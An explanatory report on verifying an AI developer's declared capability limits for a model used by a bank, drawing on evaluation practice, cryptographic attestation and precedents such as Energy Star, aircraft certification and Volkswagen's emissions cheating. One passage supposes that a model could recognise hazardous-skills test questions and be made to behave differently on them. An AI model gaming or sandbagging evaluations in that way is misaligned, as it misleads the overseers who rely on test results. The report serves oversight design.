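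A prediction that matches the result is weaker support, because both may share the same mistake. Expert expectations can also be wrong. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that an AI model might need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. But Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

### Comparing the score with outside tests

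A checker who tests M independently can refute its declaration more easily than confirm it. If an outsider gets a score of 45% from M in the permitted configuration, the declaration is void, whatever the developer's transcripts contain. A score of 28% would give only weak support for the declaration, since the outsider may have been worse at prompting M than the developer was.

Outsiders sometimes claim much higher scores than the official ones. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 for Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The claim is unverified and may concern different games, so the two figures may not be comparable. A checker should still ask for the transcripts when an outsider reports a gap this large.

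Outside testers may also depend on the developer. METR evaluated Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR's own measurement was unreliable, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion is plausible, but it rests partly on OpenAI's scores, so the bank should not count the scores and the conclusion as independent evidence.

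### Cryptographic proofs of a test result

A developer could forge a transcript or produce it with a weaker model. A cryptographic proof can rule this out without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a hash, or a similar code, that commits it to one set of weights. It then runs the test and calculates a proof that those weights produce this answer to this question. Verifying the proof takes much less computation than creating it. If the proof also covers the marking, the checker can confirm the total score without seeing M's answers, which is useful if the answers are dangerous.

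This is called a zero-knowledge proof because the checker learns only that a statement is true. The proof certifies the calculation, but the bank still has to compare its own file with the hash.

The proof has to account for every operation in the model, so creating it takes far more computation than running the test. At 1,000 tokens per question, M's test takes 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or a little over two minutes on one H100 at 40% utilisation. If creating the proof took 10,000 times as much computation, it would take 16 days on the same chip. At 50,000 tokens per question, it would take more than two years. The actual ratio depends on the method, but proving times this long could lead a developer to choose a smaller inference budget, which might lower M's score.

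### Attested tests

Attestation takes less computation because the chip runs the model in the ordinary way. The developer loads the weights, harness and questions into a protected area of the processor. The processor calculates their hashes, runs the test and signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The checker compares the hashes with those in the declaration and verifies the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the declared harness ran on the declared weights and produced the reported score.

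The checker has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, and the developer may keep the chip in its own building. Baker and colleagues note that some of the necessary security features are already common, but also list unsolved technical problems and the risk of untrustworthy suppliers. Owners might have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

A checker with its own trusted computers could run part of the test again and compare the answers. This is difficult in practice because the same weights can give slightly different answers to the same question, for example when chips add numbers in a different order. A small difference early in a long answer can change everything after it. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation. Reuel and colleagues list both the verification of model properties and verifiable audits as open problems.

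Neither technique can show that the test was good enough. ARC Prize could have obtained a valid proof or attestation for Astra's 62.7% and another for its 99.9%, because both scores were genuine. A bank that received only the first would have had excellent evidence that the score was genuine, but the score greatly understated what Astra could do. A valid certificate also doesn't show how many other runs the developer left out. Certificates would be most useful for M if an outside body had already chosen the questions, harness and budget.

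### Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic made a capability declaration of this kind when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) states that it has "CB-1" but not "CB-2" capabilities in chemistry and biology. Anthropic had explained both levels three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

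The finding about Opus 5.5 depends heavily on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found only modest differences between the two models across its tests. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce experts.

The comparison is reasonable, but it carries over any error in the earlier finding, which Anthropic held "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic also placed the previous version, Mythos 5, below CB-2, while stating that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. If Anthropic's testers had missed some of what Mythos 5.1 could do and then used similar methods on Opus 5.5, the two models would still have looked alike.

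**Published results** support part of the finding. The most detailed are for a later model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 helped with literature reviews and data analysis but often overestimated how new an idea was.

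The low feasibility scores are good evidence that the teams did not get expert-level plans. The time savings show that the models already help specialists considerably, so "below CB-2" does not mean "harmless in biology". The teams also reported significant problems with the software and tools around Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. As with Astra's harness, a better setup might have produced better reports.

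**Outside testers** support the CB-2 finding less than it may first appear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the evaluators that tested the model before release. But the statement in the system card's summary that external testing agreed with Anthropic is about the model's ability to do AI research, not weapons. An operator should ask what each evaluator tested before counting its work as support for the finding.

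Anthropic used its own judgement to compare the results with the threshold, deciding which weaknesses were disqualifying and how much each one mattered. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but he asks what result would have put it above. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. Unless Anthropic states what result would put a model above the threshold, a checker could regrade every report and still not know whether the company had applied its own rule correctly.

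The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The new wording appears harder to meet, although Anthropic calls it a clarification. Under the old wording, Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers might have been enough to cross the threshold. A declaration about CB-2 therefore needs to cite both the policy version and the model version.

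Anthropic does not rely on the finding alone. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. The finding is probably right, but an operator has to accept much of it as the company's expert opinion. Anthropic could make the finding easier to check without publishing anything dangerous. Before the next exercise, it could write down what feasibility score would count as crossing CB-2, then let outside biologists regrade the teams' reports in confidence.

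## How reliable has self-declaration been in other industries?

The bank can recheck some of what M's developer declares but has to trust the developer for the rest. Buyers of appliances, cars and apps have relied on makers' declarations for years, and auditors and researchers have looked for false ones. Self-declaration can work even if some declarations are false, as long as someone finds the false ones and the maker has to correct them.

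### Energy Star and the invented products

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than comparable models. By 2009 more than 2,400 manufacturers had put it on over 40,000 models. Buyers of some of these models could claim tax credits, and federal agencies generally had to choose labelled products. In most categories, manufacturers sent in their own energy figures and nobody checked them.

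Between June 2009 and March 2010, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to obtain the Energy Star label for invented products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how its investigators made up four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox. The programme accepted all four as partners within two weeks, and no official phoned or visited them. The investigators then submitted 20 products. Officials approved 15, rejected two and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended.

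Only four of the 20 products were in categories that required independent verification. The results for those four were very different:

| Products | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 without required outside verification | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 with required outside verification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which helps run the programme, said its energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. An official did question the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on the list, but accepted an email from the invented manufacturer confirming it. A plausibility check can catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest applicant can pass it by choosing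 a believable number. The bank's rough calculation of M's training compute has the same weakness.

The two rejections depended on outside evidence. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute had tested their fan, but officials contacted the institute and learned that it had not. Officials rejected a light bulb because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. The investigators also left out the number of an air cleaner's safety file, but officials accepted their emailed assurance without contacting the laboratory and approved the product. Four products are too few to give a reliable rate, but these cases support having M's cloud company send its records straight to the bank's auditor.

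GAO set out to deceive the programme, so its 15 approvals show how easily a fraudulent firm could get the label, not how many real products had false figures. GAO also did not test the checks made after products went on sale. Some of these worked, because manufacturers tested each other's appliances. After one such case, Haier agreed to repair four freezer models in customers' homes for free. But the EPA retested only products with high sales, and the application forms' warning about criminal penalties cited the wrong part of the US legal code.

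The agencies had already planned to bring in independent testing for most categories. *Energy Star program is under fire* (Waters, 2010) reports that Senator Susan Collins, who had requested the investigation, was preparing further changes. *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* (Graham) describes the old arrangement as an honour system. Since 2011 manufacturers have needed an outside certifier's approval before using the Energy Star label.

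### Surveys by companies that sell testing

Product surveys could show how often makers' declarations are wrong, whether by mistake or through dishonesty. The inspection industry does much of this work. In 2022 the TIC Council, which represents about 100 testing, inspection and certification companies, studied electrical consumer products sold in the EU without outside assessment. According to Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), the council wanted to know whether the products met legal safety requirements and how the assessment method affected safety. Intertek (2023) concluded from the study that the EU market was "still full of" non-compliant self-declared products and that their numbers seemed to be rising.

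Nemko and Intertek both sell testing, and the council's members would gain customers if the law required more of it. One of the council's predecessors, IFIA, told a US agency that its members' services help ensure products meet regulatory requirements. The findings may still be right, but the results of such a survey depend heavily on which products are chosen. If researchers compared cheap, unfamiliar brands that had declared their own compliance with well-known brands that had outside certificates, they would partly be measuring the difference between the brands.

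A British survey of protective equipment, such as helmets and gloves, has the same difficulty, because the British Safety Industry Federation (BSIF) published it and has an obvious reason to recommend its own register of suppliers. BSIF's *Combatting Substandard PPE* (2026) reports that 82% of the products tested from suppliers not on the register failed, while 96% of those from registered suppliers met every requirement.

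The 82% includes products with faulty documents or markings. Only 43% failed the technical tests, so 39% seem to have failed on paperwork alone. Bad paperwork breaks the law, but a helmet with the wrong label may still protect its wearer. UK law also requires outside approval for all but the simplest protective equipment, so the survey compares groups of sellers more than it compares self-declaration with certification. The gap is still too large to ignore, and one plausible reason is that registered suppliers could lose their listing.

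### Truck drivers' logging devices

Most American truck drivers who cross state lines must use an electronic logging device, which automatically records their hours so that the authorities can check whether they have driven too long. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sets the technical requirements. Since the rule took effect in 2017, manufacturers have certified their own devices and added them to the agency's list, and trucking firms choose from that list.

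The agency has since removed many devices for failing to meet the requirements, but the reported counts differ. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports 25 removals in 2025 up to the time it was written, while TruckDriversUS's *FMCSA removes more ELDs as enforcement tightens on non-compliant devices* reports 38 for the full year. Bulk Transporter's *FMCSA overhauls flawed ELD vetting process* (2025) reports 62 new entries on the list of revoked devices by early December, and hundreds in total. Some of the difference may come from counting each version of a maker's device separately. None of these figures is a failure rate, because the agency may not have examined most of the devices it has not removed.

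Removal did not always keep a bad device off the market. Trucksafe reports that some makers tried to apply again under new names or branding. A logging device is often an app on a tablet connected to the truck's engine, so a maker can rebrand it cheaply. After one round of revocations, FMCSA gave trucking firms up to 60 days to replace the revoked devices and told them to use paper logs or other logging software in the meantime. The bank would be in a similar position if its staff had come to depend on M and M's declaration then turned out to be false.

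In December 2025 the agency announced a new vetting process. According to CDLLife, officials will check each applicant's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, and compare the application with lists of current and revoked devices. This should make it harder to bring back a revoked device under another name. However, *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that the agency did not require outside certification, so the checks may not reveal that a new device records hours incorrectly.

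The agency has continued to remove devices from the list, taking off more than two dozen between the start of 2026 and late February, as FreightWaves' *FMCSA purges dozens of ELDs amid compliance crackdown* (2026) reports. Most of them had probably joined under the old system.

Inspectors use a driver's log to check whether the driver kept to the limit, but the log is only as reliable as the device that wrote it. Lockridge mentions rising complaints about faked driver logs. The bank's token log likewise depends on the software that runs M, so an auditor who relies on the log should also check that software.

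### Privacy labels in Apple's App Store

Since December 2020, Apple has asked app developers to fill in a privacy label, which tells customers what data an app collects and whether the developer links it to them. Apple does not check every label. According to CPO Magazine, it appears to enforce them through random tests.

*Honesty is the Best Policy* compared the labels of 474,669 apps with their privacy policies, which Apple also requires. The researchers trained language models to find the statements about data collection in each policy. For about 228,000 apps, or 48%, the policy indicated that the developer might link more data to users than the label disclosed. Among apps labelled "Data Not Collected", 97% had a policy that indicated otherwise.

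A mismatch shows that a developer's label and policy conflict, but not which one is wrong, so these figures do not mean that 97% of those labels were false. Many developers copy a standard policy that reserves the right to collect more data than their app does, and the researchers name such templates as one possible source of the mismatches. The researchers' software may also have misread some policies.

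Checking an app's privacy label requires running the app and watching the data it sends. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, checked a couple of dozen apps this way. *Misleading and Inaccurate iOS Privacy Labels* quotes his finding that more than a dozen had misleading or inaccurate labels. One of these, a slime game with the best possible label, sent Facebook and other companies information that included a way to track his phone. Fowler did not choose the apps at random, so his result is not an estimate for the whole store, but it does confirm that some labels were false and that Apple had not caught them.

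Comparing two statements by the same developer takes little work. The bank could do this for M by reading the declaration alongside M's model card and the developer's public framework. It would learn little if the documents agree, but a contradiction would give it a precise question to ask.

### American cars

US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards for brakes, seat belts, door locks and many other parts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before they go on sale, but it has run a testing programme since 1968, described in its *OVSC Mission*. Each year the agency buys new vehicles from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them. Because the vehicles come from dealers, a carmaker cannot prepare a special one for the test.

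The laboratories follow a written procedure for each standard. Carmakers can read it beforehand and use it for their own tests, and NHTSA advises them to test more strictly than the procedure requires, to leave a safety margin. If a vehicle fails, the carmaker can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. NHTSA then decides whether to investigate further. A carmaker that learns of a fault or a breach of the standards must notify the owners and repair every affected vehicle for free, as NHTSA explains in a presentation on enforcement.

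The law puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. The statute, which GovInfo publishes, prohibits the sale of vehicles that do not comply, except by a seller who took reasonable care and had no reason to know of the problem. A dealer who holds the manufacturer's certificate also has a defence, unless the dealer knows it is wrong. Dealers can therefore accept the manufacturer's declaration without testing the car.

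Carmakers' certifications are often wrong. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) lists 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, of which 242, affecting 7.5 million vehicles, were for breaches of federal standards. NHTSA classifies only 16 of those 242 as "influenced", which presumably means that the agency's own work prompted the recall. If so, makers began 93% of these recalls without official pressure, compared with only 41% in 2009, when NHTSA influenced 72 of 122 recalls.

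The high share for 2025 suggests that carmakers look for and admit their own mistakes, probably because the penalty for hiding a fault could be much worse than the cost of a recall. It could also mean that NHTSA does not find much. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that NHTSA had no documented standard procedures for reviewing its contractors' test reports and had not put guidance for compliance investigations into practice. Both explanations may be partly true, and the recall figures don't show how much each contributes.

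Recalls also leave some cars unrepaired. The average completion rate for recalls in 2024 was 73.4%. Rates for tyres, child seats and other equipment were lower. NHTSA attributes the difference mainly to car owners being easier to trace because they register their cars with the state.

Over the past six decades, the US road death rate has fallen by 80%. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* credits new vehicle designs, automation and federal standards. This is good evidence that the standards were worth having, but does not show that self-certification was the best way to enforce them. The government might have achieved the same fall by approving every vehicle model before sale.

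### Danish taxes and the value of outside records

None of these cases shows by itself how much of the difference comes from outside records or from the threat of a check. A Danish income tax experiment comes closer to showing this. Taxpayers declare some income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. For other income, such as wages, the employer sends its own figure to the tax authority, which can compare it with the taxpayer's.

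*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters each led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

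The evidence for the effect of the audits and letters is strong because they were assigned at random. The comparison between the two types of income is weaker evidence, because Kleven and colleagues did not randomly choose which income employers would report, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. However, the auditors probably missed some undeclared cash income, so the true difference in evasion may be larger than the measured one.

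A cloud company's bill can help check a compute declaration, much as an employer's report helps check a tax return. The Danish result is therefore a good reason to get the bill. However, the bill does not include chips rented elsewhere, just as an employer's report does not include weekend work for cash.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on subjects including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The commitment to submit these declarations is political rather than legal, and for decades fewer than half of the members submitted one in a typical year.

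The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. When the annual declarations began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part without revealing the programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about it from defectors, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that it had existed.

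Negotiators spent much of the 1990s working on a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would not reliably detect cheating and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI companies also cite the risk to secrets as a reason for avoiding inspection.

The Soviet case shows that a declaration can fail completely for years when nobody has the right to check it. One proven deception does not show how many other declarations are false, and nobody knows without inspections. Checking these declarations would also be harder than checking a car, because a laboratory may use the same equipment and microbes to develop a vaccine or a weapon. States also have far stronger motives to deceive each other than most manufacturers have to deceive their customers.

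### Four conditions

Self-declaration seems to work when the unit sold stays as the maker declared it, an agreed test measures the limit, authorities can buy and test samples, and someone they can find is penalized for a false claim. American cars largely meet all four conditions, which makes them the best example but also makes it impossible to tell from cars alone how much each condition contributes.

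| Condition | Main support | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The unit stays as declared | Cars, in contrast to apps | Weak, because the apps' labels went largely unchecked from the start |
| An agreed test measures the limit | Cars, in contrast to biological laboratories | Suggestive |
| Authorities can buy and test samples | Cars; the Danish audits; Energy Star's two rejections | Strong for checks in general, suggestive for buying samples |
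| A findable party pays | Cars, in contrast to logging devices | Suggestive |

A declaration is more likely to stay accurate if the product doesn't change afterwards. A laboratory that tests one new car learns something about thousands of others, because the factory builds them to the same design. An app developer can change what its app collects the day after filling in the privacy label. This is a good reason to expect more errors in privacy labels, but nobody has shown that updates caused the mismatches between labels and what the apps collected. Cars are also becoming easier to change after they are built. NHTSA lists recalls that makers repaired partly or wholly by sending new software to the vehicle, and a maker could use the same connection to alter a car that had already passed a test.

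**An agreed test measures the limit.** A regulator can prove a declaration false only if both sides accept the measurement. The US Department of Energy and LG Electronics disagreed about how to measure the energy use of some LG refrigerators. The department ordered LG to remove the Energy Star label, and the dispute went to court. Published tests can also be manipulated. GAO reports that federal auditors and the magazine Consumer Reports found that manufacturers could do this with computer controls in their appliances. M's developer could do something similar if M could recognise the hazardous-skills questions.

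**Authorities can buy and test samples.** The Danish tax letters changed people's behaviour before any new audit took place, so a credible threat of a check can make declarations more accurate even if officials check only a few. But a tax audit differs from a product test, and a large company may not respond to the threat as taxpayers did. The right to test is also not enough, since false labels reached customers even though Apple can run any app in its store.

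A company that is easy to find can be made to pay when its declaration is wrong. A carmaker has factories, dealers and a brand to protect, and it has to pay for its own recalls. The fictitious manufacturers that GAO created had little more than websites and mailboxes, and some makers of logging devices tried to return under another name. Carmakers may also comply more often because they employ more engineers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

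The Soviet Union was easy to find, but other countries had no practical way to hold it accountable. The treaty lets a country take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. M's developer cannot veto a claim by the bank, but the bank will recover its losses only if the contract makes the developer liable for a false declaration and the developer has the money to pay.

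## When do certification and presumed compliance add more than the maker's word?

A bank that doubts the developer's word about M could ask for a certificate. The certificate's value depends on who issued it, what they examined and who paid them. Some certificates are issued after an outside body examines the product. In other cases the law accepts the maker's own assessment until someone proves it wrong.

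### Presumption of conformity in EU law

EU product laws state what a product must achieve, such as protecting its user from electric shock, and leave most technical detail to standards. Under the presumption of conformity, if a product follows a recognised standard, the authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers until someone shows that it does not.

*Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes how a standard gains this status. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard covering part of a law. The standards bodies draft it, invite comments, vote on it and publish it, and the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission says it will review each AI standard against the Act before citing it, and that the citation gives the presumption of compliance.

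The presumption does not cover the maker's claim to have followed the standard. Suppose a standard says the handle of an electric heater must stay below 60°C. A maker whose handles stay below that limit does not have to show that 60°C is cool enough. It does have to measure the temperature, but no outside body has to check the measurement before the heater goes on sale.

An authority can rebut the presumption by testing a heater and finding a handle at 75°C. It may also find that a product follows the standard but is still dangerous. Under Article 82 of the AI Act, the authority must then require action on the AI system, even a compliant one. If the standard is inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw or restrict its citation.

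Article 40 of the Act applies the presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. The software company that built a recruitment tool on M would assess the tool itself under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It would check that its quality management system meets the Act, compare its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirm that it designed and monitors the tool as the documentation describes. Standards make more difference for biometric systems, such as face recognition, because a provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the relevant standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess the system.

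Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a product does not leave the high-risk category because its manufacturer follows standards and uses internal control, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Some manufacturers had hoped that these steps would be enough to take their products out of the category.

The AI standards are late. A document published by the Council of the EU gives the original deadline as April 2025, but the first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. Mayer Brown explains that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for the standards. The standards bodies' working methods have also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for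 AI* (2026) reports that ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised this with the Commission on 27 November.

EN 18286 covers how a company sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The presumption of compliance it gives covers that system at most. The software company could always follow an orderly procedure for testing its recruitment tool and still use a poor test.

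The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had an approved quality system but filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the silicone in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had assessed the quality system and visited the company repeatedly without noticing. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. A patient who sued TÜV argued that it would have discovered the fraud by checking the company's delivery notes. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to examine devices or business records, or to make unannounced visits, unless they had evidence of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of such devices. If M ever has a certificate, the bank should ask what the certifier examined and still get the cloud company's invoices.

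M's developer cannot use EN 18286 to support its two declared limits, because EN 18286 is a quality management standard and sets no ceiling on compute or hazardous skills. Until there is a standard for general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The code does not give a presumption of conformity, so a developer that follows it must still demonstrate compliance, though the code makes this easier. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reports on a similar voluntary EU code for labelling AI-generated content, but neither code sets a ceiling like M's.

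### Aircraft type certificates

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the US, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree which safety rules apply. The manufacturer then uses calculations, laboratory tests and test flights to show that the design meets them, and the FAA reviews the evidence before issuing the certificate. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

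The type certificate includes operating limitations. For the Cessna 172S, a four-seat aircraft, these include a maximum take-off weight of 2,550 pounds (1,157 kg) and a maximum speed of 163 knots. The limits appear in the approved flight manual and on markings in the cockpit, and federal rules require anyone who flies the aircraft to comply with them. A flying club that buys a Cessna second-hand must still comply with them although it has no contract with the manufacturer, whereas the bank has to keep to M's configuration only because it signed a contract.

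Owners also need approval for changes to the design. Approval is simple for a minor change, which has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability. Fitting a more powerful engine is a major change. A company that wants to sell such a conversion must show that the modified aircraft still meets the rules, and the FAA can then issue the company a supplemental type certificate with new limitations. If someone discovers a dangerous fault years later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive that requires every owner to inspect, repair or restrict their aircraft.

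This is the closest existing model for a limit that a developer declares and an operator keeps. An AI version might look like this:

| Aviation | Counterpart for model M |
|---|---|
| Approved design | The weights and the signed manifest |
| Operating limitations | At most 200 copies, no internet access, human approval of payments |
| Major change | Further training, a new tool or a larger inference budget |
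| Supplemental type certificate | Approval of the bank's modified version after new tests |
| Airworthiness directive | An order to every operator after someone finds a prompt that takes M's score above 40% |

The AI Act has a weaker rule on changes. A provider must reassess a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but where internal control applies, the provider again does the assessment itself.

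Airlines' safety record is consistent with type certification working well. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on the larger US passenger airlines killed more than one person. But pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also contributed, and no experiment has compared certified airliners with uncertified ones.

Engineers also understand the limits of aircraft better than AI developers understand the limits of models. An airliner's structure must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and engineers can test a wing until it breaks. M's training compute is 37% below its ceiling, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its training compute rises from that level to the ceiling. The distance from the ceiling is therefore a poor measure of safety.

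Time is another difficulty. The FAA says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, whereas Anthropic published system cards for new models twice within three weeks in September 2026. An AI regulator that had to approve every major change would need far more experts than it is likely to have, and would be tempted to let developers' employees do some of the work.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

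The FAA has long authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers to make some findings on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It later extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, without telling the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed. Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

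The US House transport committee's final report on the aircraft, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA. This included the result of a 2012 simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

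Manufacturers' employees had helped certify earlier airliners that proved very safe, so one disaster does not show that delegation always fails. The FAA also made a serious mistake by letting the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, even though its own analysis then estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve individual employees for certification work and prohibited companies from interfering with that work.

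Staff at an AI developer would know their models better than most officials. But a regulator that relied on them would need to hear about every change to the configuration and see the tests that went badly. If it saw only what the developer chose to send, its certificate would add little to the developer's own declaration.

### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

An outside auditor may still depend on the company for its next contract. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this dependence matters. Industrial plants there had to commission regular pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

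*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new arrangement and left the rest with the old one. Under the new arrangement, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

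Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most.

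This is strong evidence that the new arrangement caused the improvement, because the plants that got it were chosen by chance. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a difference in skill between firms cannot explain the result. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get a smaller benefit.

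Paying for accuracy would be harder with AI models. Two teams measuring the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, but two competent teams testing M might honestly get scores of 31% and 38%. If auditors earned more for agreeing with each other, both teams might use the same ordinary prompting method. For a ceiling on hazardous skills, it would be better to reward a team that finds a higher score and provides the transcripts to prove it.

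AI evaluators already describe a similar dependence on their clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many evaluators are small organisations, and that their staff may own shares in the companies they assess or later take jobs there.

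Licensing the auditors may not solve this. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies that rated packages of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified those agencies, but banks paid for the ratings, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The comparison rests on one industry's failure, but the Gujarat experiment supports his point about who chooses the auditor.

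### Volkswagen's diesel cars

An honest auditor can still get a misleading result if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency certified them. The cars' software detected the test from signals such as speed, steering and engine running time, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In September 2015 the agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

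Researchers at West Virginia University had already found the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on public roads. In their 2014 results, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. A BMW generally stayed within the limit, so road conditions were unlikely to explain the high readings. From 2017 the EU required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test.

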